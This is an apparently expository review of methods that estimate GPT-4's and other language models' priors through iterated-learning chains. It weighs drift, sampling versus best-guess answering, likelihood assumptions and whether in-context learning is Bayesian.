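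They also compared two models of how the students answered. The model in which each student draws a proportion from the posterior assigned an average probability of 0.41 to the next student's actual count, while the model in which each student uses a single best estimate assigned 0.30. On this task, then, people look more like the samplers that the theorem requires.

Reali and Griffiths ran a control experiment with coins to check that chains don't always run to the extremes, whatever people expect. The first participant in each of ten new families watched an experimenter flip a quarter ten times and get nine heads and one tail, or the opposite. The experimenter had secretly swapped in a two-headed or two-tailed coin to get the right count. The participant then predicted ten more flips, and these predictions set the number of heads that the next person saw. In nine of the ten families, the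 counts moved towards an even split. The best-fitting prior was Beta(4.38, 4.38), which has its peak at 0.5. In the tenth family, the first person saw nine tails and one head and predicted ten tails, and the later members also made extreme predictions. A prior that put 95% of its weight on almost perfectly fair coins and 5% on a U-shaped distribution explained all ten families better than a single Beta prior did.

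GPT-4 also did the coin task. It was instructed to imagine that it was a participant in a psychology experiment, evaluating the bias in a coin. Given the number of heads and tails in ten flips, it had to say how many heads there would be in 100. After 12 rounds, most of the answers were close to 0 or 100.

In their 2024 preprint, Zhu and Griffiths say that this U-shaped prior matches human priors. But they compare it with human chains about names for objects, and with the distribution of phrases describing probabilities in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. When people did the task with coins, they settled around 50% instead. So GPT-4 behaves with coins as people do with words, which is a much weaker match than the comparison suggests.

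The difference may arise because people watched someone flip what looked like an ordinary quarter, which they know is close to fair, whereas GPT-4 had only a description, and a request to evaluate "the bias" in a coin suggests that there is one. But it's also possible that GPT-4 simply repeated the proportion in the prompt, as in Cui and Yu's objection, in which case the chain would drift to the ends even without a prior that favors them. The reported convergence by round 1 is puzzling because Zhu and Griffiths also describe the distribution as shifting gradually towards a U shape over the 12 rounds.

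### Everyday quantities

The lifespan chain comes from the third task, which grew out of a dispute over whether individuals know much about the world. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict totals from a single number, such as a man's lifespan from his age or a film's total earnings from its takings so far. The median answers were close to those of a Bayesian who knew the real distributions. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei replied that each person had given only one answer per question, so the knowledge might exist only in the crowd. In their model, MinK, a person recalls a couple of examples and answers with the smallest one that exceeds the number in the question, or adds a bit to that number if none does. Averaged over many people with different memories, MinK reproduced the 2006 results slightly better than the Bayesian model did.

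Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, realised that a chain within one person would distinguish between the two accounts. Under MinK, someone who remembers two men, one who died at 70 and one at 89, answers 70 when asked about a 50-year-old. The computer then draws an age of at most 70, the smallest remembered value is still 70, and the chain stays there. A Bayesian who samples from the posterior would keep giving different answers, spread over the prior. The experiment's distributions were inconsistent with MinK and close to what the Bayesian model predicts for someone who knows roughly how lifespans or film earnings vary. Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that individuals have fairly sophisticated knowledge of these quantities.

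Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 to predict all six quantities from that experiment. Each prompt briefly described a situation. In one, a friend shares her favourite line of a poem, and GPT-4 has to use that line's position to guess how many lines the poem has. In another, GPT-4 has to predict a film's length from how long some friends have been watching it. Most prompts began by telling GPT-4 that it was an expert, for example at predicting the lengths of poems.

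The numbers of rounds to convergence make sense given the shapes of the distributions. Lifespans cluster around one value. Half of the first ages drawn from a starting lifespan of 150 fall below 75, and an answer about a man of that age will usually be an ordinary lifespan, so the chain forgets its start almost at once. Film earnings have no typical size. They roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of a total h falls off as 1/h^γ for some constant γ. The likelihood contributes another factor of 1/h, so if a film has taken t so far, the posterior for its total is

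p(h | t) ∝ 1/h^(γ+1), for h above t.

This curve has the same shape for every t, so the prediction is always the same multiple of the current takings. The median is 2^(1/γ) × t. If γ is 1.5, a film that has earned $100 million should end up at about $159 million, and one that has earned $1 billion at about $1.59 billion. In each round of a chain, the computer's random draw lowers the last answer and the next prediction raises it. For a sampler with γ at 1.5, a typical round multiplies the answer by about 0.72 (the geometric mean), so a chain would take about seven rounds to fall from $3 billion to $300 million. The reported figure for GPT-4 was 11 rounds, so the estimated prior for film earnings comes from chains that had only just settled when they ended.

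For all six quantities, the most common answers from GPT-4 and from people were about the same. They differed most on how long Pharaohs reigned. People overestimate these reigns because they apply modern ideas about lifespan to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were closer to the historical record.

### How close the match is

Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye. They had the human results only as published figures, so they set these next to histograms of GPT-4's answers and didn't compute any measure of distance. Comparing by eye is enough to see that two peaks are in the same place, but is much less reliable for judging their widths or tails. The two versions of the work also differ in how strongly they state the conclusion. According to the 2024 preprint, GPT-4's priors "correspond closely" to those of people. The 2025 conference version says they match in overall shape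 and mode, and adds that GPT-4's are often less variable.

GPT-4's distributions may be narrower because the human histograms pool many people, while GPT-4's 100 chains all come from the same model. If one person expects cakes to take 30 minutes and another 50, the combined histogram is wider than either person's own prior. If pooling explains the difference, GPT-4's narrow distribution could be an accurate picture of its prior. Another possibility is that GPT-4 gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same question, even at temperature 1. In that case, the answers wouldn't be posterior samples, and we could infer little about the prior from the width of the distribution.

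Even a precise comparison with people would be limited evidence for the method, because nobody knows GPT-4's true priors. Agreement with people supports the method only if we already expect GPT-4 to share their expectations. That's plausible for a model trained on human writing, but it makes disagreements hard to interpret. We can attribute GPT-4's difference from people about Pharaohs to better information about ancient Egypt, but if it had done worse than people, we could just as easily have attributed that to a different prior. The amoeba experiment was a better test in this respect, because Griffiths and colleagues could estimate the prior from individual choices and then check whether the chains followed it.

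Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their interpretation depends on a key assumption that language models act as approximate Bayesian agents whose responses follow the posterior distribution. In support, they cite research suggesting that models trained to predict the next word can represent the hidden process that produced a text, and that in-context learning can be understood as implicit Bayesian inference. They add that the exact relationship between Bayesian inference and a model's word-by-word probabilities needs more investigation, and that it's still unclear how a model would acquire human-like priors from its training text.

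## Whether the model samples from a posterior or returns a best guess

In GPT-4's coin chains, most final answers were near 0 or 100 heads out of 100, and Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this U shape as GPT-4's prior. Cui and Yu found that hard to believe, because such a prior would assign nearly all its probability to completely one-sided coins. They showed that a responder that only repeats the proportion in its prompt would produce the same U shape.

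A responder that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate always predicts 30 heads in 100 flips when the prompt reports 3 heads in 10. This estimate is the probability of heads that makes the observed flips most likely, and it doesn't depend on a prior.

### How a chain drifts with no prior behind it

If the current answer is a proportion p, the computer flips a coin N times with probability p of heads. The next prompt then reports Np heads on average, and the next answer averages p. The average answer across many chains therefore stays the same from round to round.

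Individual chains do move. With 10 flips, the next answer after 50 heads out of 100 has a standard deviation of 16 heads, so a jump to 30 or 70 is common. Eventually all ten flips come up the same. If they are all heads, the responder predicts 100 heads, the computer flips a coin that can only land heads, and the chain stays at 100. The same happens at all tails. A chain can leave any other answer, so every chain eventually ends at 0 or 100 heads.

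The average answer across chains stays at the starting proportion. Once every chain has reached 0 or 1, that average is the share of chains at 1, so this share equals the starting proportion. If a hundred chains start at 0.3, about 30 end at all heads and about 70 at all tails.

To see how fast this happens, we can follow p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at either end. Writing p′ for the next answer, its variance is p(1 − p)/N, so

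E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/N = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/N)

If GPT-4 had only repeated the proportion of heads, p, that it saw in 10 flips, the expected value of p(1 − p) would have shrunk by a tenth in every round, and after 12 rounds it would have been 0.9¹², or 0.28, of what it was. If Zhu and Griffiths' 100 chains were split evenly between their three starting points of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, about a third of them would then have been at exactly 0 heads and another third at exactly 100, so the distribution would have been a symmetric U even without a prior.

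The same arithmetic describes genetic drift, in which chance alone eventually makes a gene variant universal or extinct in a small population, even if the variant gives its carriers no advantage. *Structural Drift* extends the idea to chains of learners like those in the game of telephone, where random fluctuations in small samples also drive the changes.

### Six models on the coin task

If a model samples from a posterior, the chain's results should eventually stop depending on its starting point, whereas they will always depend on it if the model repeats the proportions it sees. To tell which is happening, Cui and Yu varied the starting point from 0 to 10 heads and compared the final distributions. They used Zhu and Griffiths' prompt, with 10 flips per round and a temperature of 1.

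| Model | Where the coin chains settled | Same from every start? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | No |
| GPT-4o | All heads | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | A bell shape around 50 heads | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A bell shape around 50 heads | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly few heads, tailing off towards many | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | At or near all tails | Yes |

The result for GPT-4o mini is convincing because it matches a specific prediction of the drift argument. The share of its chains that ended at all heads rose linearly with the starting number of heads, along the predicted line.

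Cui and Yu didn't test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths used, so they haven't shown that its U shape came from drift. But of their six models, only the one that repeated proportions produced a U. On the causal task, Zhu and Griffiths checked whether the recovered prior explains further answers. They skipped this check on the proportion task, reasoning that the prior has too weak an effect on any single estimate. Sorting their existing final answers by starting point would help test for drift, which predicts averages of 30, 50 and 70 heads for the three groups.

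GPT-4o's chains went to all heads from every start. Cui and Yu found that the model avoids predicting 0 heads, and even a weak aversion of this kind could produce that result without a firm belief in two-headed coins. If a model that is shown ten tails predicts 1 head in 100 instead of 0, the next ten flips include at least one head about 10% of the time. About one in ten of the chains at all tails therefore leaves in each round, while chains at all heads stay there, so given enough rounds every chain ends at all heads. Gemma-2-2B instead avoided predicting 100 heads.

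### What the starting point can't reveal

Cui and Yu's rule is that a model is probably sampling if its final distribution is the same from every start, and probably not otherwise. Their results for GPT-4o and Gemma cast some doubt on this rule. Both models count as probably sampling under it, but Cui and Yu suggest that both may be nearly deterministic except when the flips are all heads or all tails.

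The agent that believed in lifespans of 60, 80 and 100, with prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, shows the problem more clearly. Suppose it always names the most probable lifespan instead of sampling. It then answers 80 for any age up to 80 and 100 for any older age. A chain at 60 moves to 80 in the next round. A chain at 100 stays there only if the computer draws an age above 80, which happens a fifth of the time, so fewer than 1% of the chains that start at 100 are still there after three rounds. A chain at 80 stays there because the computer can't draw an age above 80. Every chain therefore ends at 80 regardless of where it started, and the agent passes the test even though half of its prior lies on the other two lifespans.

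In the lifespan task, all six models' chains converged to similar distributions from different starts, and Cui and Yu conclude from this that the models sample from a posterior. They rule out maximum-likelihood guessing, in which a model would predict that the man dies at his current age, but not a model that has a prior and answers with the peak or the average of its posterior. Such a model's answers would still vary from round to round, because the ages in the prompts vary.

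The test can also wrongly reject a learner that does sample from its posterior. Cui and Yu argue that dependence on the starting point is enough to show that a chain isn't doing Gibbs sampling, but that holds only if the chain has run long enough for the effect of the starting point to fade. Consider a learner that samples correctly and has a mildly U-shaped prior, Beta(0.5,0.5). With 10 flips per round, the average across chains keeps 10/11 of its distance from the prior mean each round, so 32% of that distance remains after 12 rounds. Chains that started from 0 heads would still average 34% heads, and chains that started from 10 would average 66%.

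A weaker prior makes the two kinds of responder almost impossible to tell apart this way. Reali and Griffiths' estimate for people naming objects was Beta(0.026,0.026). A sampler with that prior would keep 94% of the starting distance after 12 rounds, and would need about 134 rounds to lose half of it. GPT-4's U shape supposedly matches that prior, but 12 rounds are hardly enough to distinguish that prior from having no prior.

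The Mann-Whitney test that Zhu and Griffiths report as a convergence test for their causal chains can miss a chain that hasn't settled. Neither they nor Cui and Yu discuss this limitation, but it follows from how the test works. The test takes every pair made of one number from each set and counts how often the first is larger. If that happens about half the time, the test finds no difference. Suppose one set has a hundred answers clustered around 50, and the other has half its hundred answers at 0 and half at 100. An answer from the second set is larger than one from the first half the time, so the test finds no difference even though the two distributions are very different.

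Coin chains that start symmetrically around 0.5 stay symmetric as they drift. If Zhu and Griffiths tested for convergence by comparing the answers in one round with those in another, the coin chains would have passed immediately, while they were still spreading toward 0 and 1. This would explain why they list the coin chains as converged by round 1.

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, would do better. Under pure drift from those three starting points, about 1% of answers are at 0 heads after the first round and 33% after the twelfth. With 100 chains, a gap of about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level. Even this test can't show that a chain has converged, because a slow chain may change too little between two rounds for any test to detect.

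### Varying the amount of evidence

Another way to check whether the model samples from its posterior is to change how much evidence each prompt contains. If a learner samples from its posterior, the chain settles on the same prior whether the learner sees one coin flip or a hundred. If it gives a best guess, the final distribution usually changes with the amount of evidence.

In an extreme example, each prompt gives the lifespan agent the man's age in three photographs, taken at random points in his life. Three ages are stronger evidence than one, and if all of them are 60 or below they favour a short life, because a man who lived to 80 or 100 would probably have been older in at least one. The most probable lifespan is then 60. A chain at 60 can only produce ages up to 60, so it stays there, while chains at 80 and 100 eventually draw three ages of 60 or below and move to 60. The best-guess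 chains therefore all end at 60, whereas they all end at 80 with one age per prompt. An agent that sampled from the posterior would give shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for lifespans of 60, 80 and 100 in both cases.

The change is smaller with coins. The table shows how widely the final answers vary, in heads out of 100, for a learner that always reports the mean of its posterior.

| Prior | Standard deviation, 1 flip per round | 10 flips | 100 flips | A sampler, any number of flips |
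|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 17 | 22 | 22 | 29 |
| Beta(5,5) | 5 | 9 | 11 | 15 |

The starting point has no lasting effect on any of these chains, so varying it wouldn't reveal the problem. The spread would be too narrow in every case, and going from 1 flip to 10 would show this more clearly than going from 10 to 100. But a model that repeats "3 out of 10" may treat "1 out of 1" quite differently, in which case changing the number of flips also changes how the model responds to the evidence.

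In Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, if the languages agree about half of all objects and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, learners who choose the more probable language end up with the favoured one about 95% of the time. This holds for any prior between 0.5 and 0.95, so the final distribution can't be used to tell a slight preference from a strong one. If speakers make mistakes 20% of the time, the share falls to 86%, although the learners' preferences are the same.

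Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, concluded that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong linguistic universals. A feature found in nearly every language may therefore reflect only a mild preference among learners. Similarly, when a language model's chains all end in one place, the model may have only a mild preference for it.

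Learners can also fall between sampling and maximising. A simple model of such a learner raises every posterior probability to a power r and rescales the results to add up to 1. With r at 1 the learner samples, and as r grows it gives its best guess more often. Temperature does the same thing to a language model's token probabilities, with r equal to 1 divided by the temperature, so for single-token answers a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to r = 2. The lifespan agent with r = 2 and one age per prompt settles at shares of 0.22, 0.65 and 0.13. These shares make 60 look more likely than 100 when the agent's prior gives them equal probability, even though the shares look like a reasonable prior and are the same from every start.

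*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, by Ren, Guo and colleagues, models a series of language models that learn from each other's output as Bayesian agents. Each agent always chooses the most probable hypothesis and then generates examples from it. The paper's main proposition is that after enough generations all the probability ends up on one hypothesis, at a peak of the prior. A good hypothesis can disappear from the chain even if its prior probability is only slightly lower than that of the one that remains.

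Best-guess chains don't always settle on the peak of the prior. In Griffiths and Kalish's example, the chain keeps returning to the less favoured language about 5% of the time, and the lifespan chain with three photographs ends at 60, which isn't the peak. Griffiths and Kalish expect the final distribution to be centred roughly on the peak, with a spread that depends on how often hypotheses change between rounds. They base this on the similarity between best-guess chains and an algorithm called stochastic expectation-maximisation.

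Ren and colleagues and Zhu and Griffiths make opposite assumptions about how a model responds to the examples in its prompt. Ren and colleagues support theirs with a second proposition, which states that a model generating from such examples in effect chooses the most probable rule behind them and then follows it. This is reasonable when the examples leave only one plausible rule, because sampling and maximising then give nearly the same answer. Ten coin flips leave many plausible values, so the choice of assumption matters a great deal here.

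The most direct way to tell whether a model samples or returns a best guess is to repeat a single prompt many times. If the prompt reports 3 heads in 10 flips, a model that repeats proportions returns 30 every time, and one that reports the posterior mean under a flat prior returns 33 every time. A model that samples from that posterior gives answers with a standard deviation of 13. Under the very weak Beta(0.026,0.026) prior the standard deviation would be 14, so this test works even there, where varying the starting point fails. Variation alone doesn't prove that a model samples, since rounding habits and ambiguous wording also produce it, but a model that gives the same answer a hundred times is clearly not sampling.

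### Whether models can draw at random at all

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models from the Qwen3, Gemini and OLMo-3 families for random draws from simple distributions, one draw per call. When asked for a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, the models strongly preferred some digits, such as 7. For the four models in the main tests, the probability that a uniform sampler would produce such an uneven result was below 10⁻²³⁴. The models also failed to sample correctly from continuous ranges and normal distributions, and larger or newer models weren't reliably better.

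Such tiny probabilities partly reflect the large number of draws, but the biases were also large in practical terms. In one test, the model had to choose one of four servers to inspect for intruders and was told to give each an equal chance. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.5 Flash inspected their least favoured server about 0.1% of the time instead of 25%. Gemini-3 Flash inspected its least favoured server 3.4% of the time.

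Adjusting the sampling temperature didn't solve the problem. Gu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and then up to 10. Higher temperatures brought the answers closer to the target, but the answers never passed the tests, and at the highest settings the models often failed to return a usable number. Stopping the models from reasoning before they answered didn't help either. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100 without reasoning first, Qwen3 answered 42 every time. Zhu and Griffiths ran their chains under nearly the same condition, asking for a single value and nothing else.

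The most useful comparison for the chain method is with base models, which are trained only on raw text. Gu and colleagues looked at the probabilities the models assigned to each digit before choosing one.

| Model | Highest probability for any digit | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 14% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | under 0.01% |
| OLMo3-7B, base | 14% | 6% |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 69% | 0.02% |

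Both base models were fairly close to the correct 10%, so the later training seems to have concentrated the probabilities on a few answers. If it does the same to predictions about lifespans and coins, a model at temperature 1 will behave like a learner with r well above 1. An experimenter who wants posterior samples may do better with a base model, if it can follow the prompt.

These experiments only partly test what the chain requires. Gu and colleagues told the models which distribution to use and asked them to be random, whereas a model in a chain has to make a prediction, and the randomness comes from how the software picks tokens. A model could be bad at picking random digits and still spread its predictions sensibly, but the wording of the chain prompts gives little reason to expect this. Someone who has to give a single prediction for the number of heads in 100 flips will be most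 accurate with a best guess, and developers train models to be accurate.

The best evidence for the Bayesian reading comes from Gupta and colleagues, who found that models broadly follow Bayesian updating as they see more flips of a biased coin, and that the models' errors come mainly from poor priors. This supports the idea that models combine a prior with evidence, but it doesn't show that they sample from the posterior. The correct probability of heads on the next flip is the posterior mean, so a model could get that probability exactly right and still return a best guess, by predicting the same proportion of heads in 100 flips.

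Models sample much better when the randomness comes from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, and the models converted it to the corresponding value of the target distribution. With this method, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for bell curves. The biases returned when the models had to generate their own starting number for a random-number algorithm.

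Adding a random number to each prompt could repair the chains. If the number were 0.9, for example, the model would give the age that it is 90% sure a 51-year-old man won't outlive. If its stated percentiles are right, the answers are posterior samples. However, the model now has to work out its beliefs explicitly, and it may fall back on published life tables, as it might if asked directly for the distribution.

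## Whether the model's answers fit the assumed likelihood and one another

A life table shows how much longer men of each age go on to live. Suppose a model answered every question in the lifespan chain by drawing at random from such a table, in exactly the proportions the table gives for each age. The chain still wouldn't settle on the table's distribution of lifespans, because the computer would pick ages in a different way from the one the model's answers assume.

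### Two readings of "a random 70-year-old man"

Zhu and Griffiths prompt the model for the lifespan of "a random T-year-old man", with a number in place of T. A Bayesian who knows that the computer draws this number uniformly gives each possible lifespan h a likelihood of 1/h. But the prompt doesn't mention a draw. If T is 70, a model could just as reasonably estimate the lifespans of all men who are now 70. It would then rule out lifespans below 70 and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged, with no 1/h factor.

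The table shows the difference for the agent that believes in lifespans of 60, 80 and 100.

| Lifespan | Prior | Answers about a 30-year-old, with the 1/h factor | Answers about a 30-year-old, without it | Where the chain settles without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

Zhu and Griffiths don't work out the last column, but the derivation is short. Suppose the current answers follow a distribution proportional to h × p(h), where p(h) is the model's prior. The computer picks each age up to h with probability 1/h, so the probability of a particular lifespan and age together is proportional to

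h × p(h) × 1/h = p(h), for any age up to h.

Among chains with the same age, the lifespans follow the prior, cut off below that age. The model draws its next answer from this same distribution, so the draw leaves the distribution of lifespans unchanged. The chain therefore settles on h × p(h), rescaled to sum to 1.

If the prior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of the final distribution is μ + σ²/μ. For the toy agent, this moves the average lifespan from 80 to 82.5, a shift too small to notice in a histogram of 100 answers. The error is much larger for quantities that vary more. An exponential prior, in which larger values are always less common, has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the chain doubles the mean.

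The distorted distribution describes lifespans among the men alive at any moment, if the same number are born every year. A man who lives to 100 is alive for longer than one who lives to 60, so long-lived men make up a larger share of living men than of men born. The shares among living men are 0.1875, 0.5 and 0.3125. The chain produces these shares instead of the model's prior, which was about men at birth.

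Questions about ages can't show whether a model includes the 1/h factor, however many are asked. An agent that has the prior p(h) and leaves out the factor gives exactly the same answers as an agent that has a prior proportional to h × p(h) and includes it. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting the model's answers to more questions of this kind, but it matters to anyone who interprets the chain's result as what the model believes about lifespans in general.

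For film earnings, leaving out the factor could stop the chain from settling. With a power-law prior that falls off as 1/h^1.5, a model that includes the factor predicts a median total of about 1.6 times the takings so far. A model that leaves it out predicts four times the takings, and a typical round then multiplies the answer by about 2.7, so the chain climbs until it reaches the largest total to which the model assigns any probability. Other knowledge could push the chain down instead. Films often earn most of their money in the first few weeks, so at a random point in a film's run its takings may already be close to the total. If a model therefore adds only 20% to the takings in the prompt, a typical round shrinks the answer to 0.44 of what it was, and the chain ends up among films that earned almost nothing.

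Zhu and Griffiths describe their likelihoods as generic functions that reasonably match how the data arise. This is fair for a cake that someone notices in the oven, but more doubtful for a friend's favourite line of a poem, which may well be the first or the last.

### Superhuman AI, zero emissions and a colony on Mars

The assumed likelihood matters most in the chains about events that haven't happened yet. Zhu and Griffiths chose three events that each have an earlier stage, to copy the format of the lifespan task. Each prompt gives a year for the earlier stage and asks when the event might follow. The computer then draws the next year for the earlier stage uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. All the chains started from 2200.

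| Event GPT-4 predicts | Earlier stage in the prompt | Converged by round | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Human-level AI | 5 | 2042 |
| Zero carbon emissions | 100% renewable energy | 5 | 2045 |
| Mars colony | Moon colony | 9 | 2050 |

These medians come from a prior only if GPT-4 treats the earlier stage as equally likely in any year from 2024 up to the later one. Zhu and Griffiths chose the uniform distribution to assume as little as possible about how the two stages relate, but it's a strong assumption. If superhuman AI arrives in 2060, a uniform likelihood makes human-level AI as probable in 2025 as in 2059. Someone who believed this and heard that human-level AI arrives in 2035 would learn little about when superhuman AI arrives, except that it comes later.

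A more natural way to answer is to take the year in the prompt and add the time the second step should take. Suppose a responder always adds the same gap. If its last answer was x years after 2024, the computer's draw averages x/2 years after 2024, and the next answer averages x/2 plus the gap. Over many rounds, the average answer settles at twice the gap after 2024. The median is slightly lower, at about 1.89 times the gap, because the distribution has a long tail of late years. A responder that added 9.5 years would end at a median of 2042. Adding 11 years gives 2045 and adding 14 gives 2050, the medians for zero emissions and Mars.

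This responder has no opinion about when human-level AI will arrive. A responder that expected human-level AI in 2100 and superhuman AI in 2110 would still add ten years to whatever date it saw, and its chains would end at a median of 2043. The chains would also pass a check for convergence, because the effect of starting at 2200 halves in each round, leaving the average answer only about five years too late after five rounds.

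Nothing published with the medians shows that GPT-4 answered by adding a gap to the year in the prompt, but this would be easy to test. If it did, changing that year from 2030 to 2040 should move its typical answer by ten years. If it followed the uniform likelihood, the odds of 2050 relative to 2060 should be the same for both prompts. The experimenters could also raise the earliest possible year from 2024 to 2034 and run new chains. The median would change little if GPT-4 had a prior over dates with most of its probability after 2034, but would move by the full ten years if GPT-4 was adding a gap.

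The medians do show that GPT-4, when required to name a year, doesn't place the second stage centuries after the first, but they are weak evidence of its prior for the date of either stage. Zhu and Griffiths note that a 2023 survey of AI experts put the 50% point for superhuman AI at 2047, and they suggest that such chains could give researchers a first estimate of people's beliefs before anyone runs a survey. A chain that reaches 2042 by adding 9.5 years to random dates after 2024 would be close to the experts' figure by coincidence.

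### A chain can settle with no joint distribution behind it

A Markov chain with finitely many possible answers has exactly one stationary distribution if each answer has some chance of following any other. This is true whether or not the answers are consistent with one another. A steady histogram therefore shows that the chain has run long enough, but not whether a prior produced it.

Conditional distributions are compatible if some joint distribution produces all of them. In the lifespan chain, the computer supplies the probability of an age given a lifespan, p(d | h), and the model supplies the probability of a lifespan given an age, q(h | d). By Bayes' rule, the two are compatible if

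q(h | d) / p(d | h) = (a factor that depends only on h) × (a factor that depends only on d).

The chain settles on the distribution given by the factor for h, rescaled to add up to 1. The model that ignores the 1/h factor passes this test, but its factor for h is h × p(h) instead of the expected p(h). The responder that adds a fixed gap fails because, under its rule, the later date determines exactly when the earlier stage happened, while the computer draws the earlier date from a wide range.

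Failures of this kind are easier to see when a model supplies all the conditionals. Choi and colleagues study a procedure in which a model fills in one feature of an object at a time. A prompt might list a cat's breed, age and how many hours it sleeps, and leave its coat blank. The model fills in the coat, the program blanks out another feature at random, and the process repeats, with the remaining features listed in a new random order each time.

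Suppose cats have only two features, age and how much they sleep. A model gives a 90% chance that an old cat sleeps a lot and a 10% chance that a young cat does, but it gives a 50% chance that a cat is old however much it sleeps. No joint distribution fits all these answers, because age and sleep are closely related in the first two and unrelated in the last. The chain still settles, and if the program picks the feature to redraw at random, 70% of the cats end up either old and sleepy or young and wakeful. This figure is the average of 90%, the share just after the model redraws sleep, and 50%, the share just after it redraws age. It therefore depends on the procedure, and redrawing sleep three times as often as age would raise it to 80%.

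Statisticians call a collection of separately specified conditionals like these a dependency network. Yamakoshi and colleagues interpreted BERT's word predictions the same way in an earlier study. Choi and colleagues point out that the stationary distribution of such a network is only one of several reasonable compromises. Another is the joint distribution whose conditionals come closest to the model's, and the two can differ. Redrawing the features in a fixed order instead of a random one can also change the result.

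Choi and colleagues then ask when their chain has a simple interpretation. They compare it with a model that writes the whole list of features in one pass, in a random order. The chain settles on the same distribution as this one-pass method under two assumptions:

- The probability that the model assigns to the known features doesn't depend on the order in which the prompt lists them.
- The probability that it assigns to the complete list is the same whichever feature comes last.

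In the proof, the program shuffles the known features in each step, so the effective conditional is an average over many orders. An average of conditional probabilities equals the conditional probability of the averaged joint distribution only if every order has the same weight, which the first assumption ensures. The second assumption makes this conditional equal to the one-pass method's, whichever feature the program has blanked out. All the conditionals then come from a single joint distribution, which ordinary Gibbs sampling leaves unchanged. If every value also has some chance of being chosen, that distribution is the only one the chain can settle on.

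Choi and colleagues say that the assumptions do not hold in general. Their proposition is also less reassuring than it looks, because it applies when both assumptions hold, and writing the list in one pass then gives the same distribution with much less computation. When the assumptions fail, the chain gives a different distribution, and the argument for preferring it depends on experiments.

Zhu and Griffiths' chains require less of the model, since the computer supplies half of the conditionals, but GPT-4's answers at different ages still have to be consistent with one another. Zhu and Griffiths didn't fit Bayesian models to its answers about everyday quantities, reasoning that with a uniform likelihood the posterior depends only on the prior. This assumes that GPT-4 gives the same odds of dying at 80 rather than 90 for a man of 30 as for a man of 70. Repeating the prompt a few hundred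 times at each age would test this assumption.

### Whether in-context learning follows Bayes' rule

If models generally learned from their prompts by Bayes' rule, one could take compatibility for granted. Zhu and Griffiths cite the best-known argument for this view, *An explanation of in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021). In that paper's setup, each training document has a hidden concept, such as a topic or format, that governs how one word follows another. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the words so far. Examples in a prompt are then evidence about the concept, and an ideal predictor weighs them by Bayes' rule.

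*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) explains that this result is a theorem about an ideal predictor trained on a particular mixture of artificial sources that differ clearly enough from one another, not about arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. It also describes newer experiments in which Agarwal, Dalal and Misra trained small networks on problems with known Bayesian answers, and concludes that a trained network can approximate those answers in controlled tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the hidden-concept account to large models in practical settings.

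*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) provides the main test on the other side. It starts from exchangeability, which means that the probability of a set of observations doesn't depend on their order. Coin flips are the standard example. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, predictions for an exchangeable sequence are those of a Bayesian with some prior. Exchangeability also implies the martingale property. For example, if a model sees 50 flips and then generates 24 more itself, its prediction for the next flip should be the same on average as before it generated them, because it has learned nothing from the flips it invented.

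Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Over 25 further flips, the models' statistics mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100, they fell outside it more often. With bell-shaped data, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simple task about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

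This conclusion overstates the problem for the chain method. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that small errors add up over a long sequence. A model that departs from Bayesian behaviour on 1% of flips does so at least once in 22% of runs of 25 flips and 63% of runs of 100. The coin chain avoids long runs because each prompt reports only the latest totals, so the order of the flips can't affect the model's answer. GPT-4's failure on the shorter runs is more troubling, since length is a less likely explanation. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do worse than GPT-3, which fits Gu and colleagues' finding that base models draw random digits more evenly.

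Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly within one prompt, and read the exact probability of each option from the model's outputs. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independent answers in the prompt at the start removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues see the levelling off as the model becoming coherent, though they grant that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) instead tests whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which it will revise that belief, which can't happen for a Bayesian.

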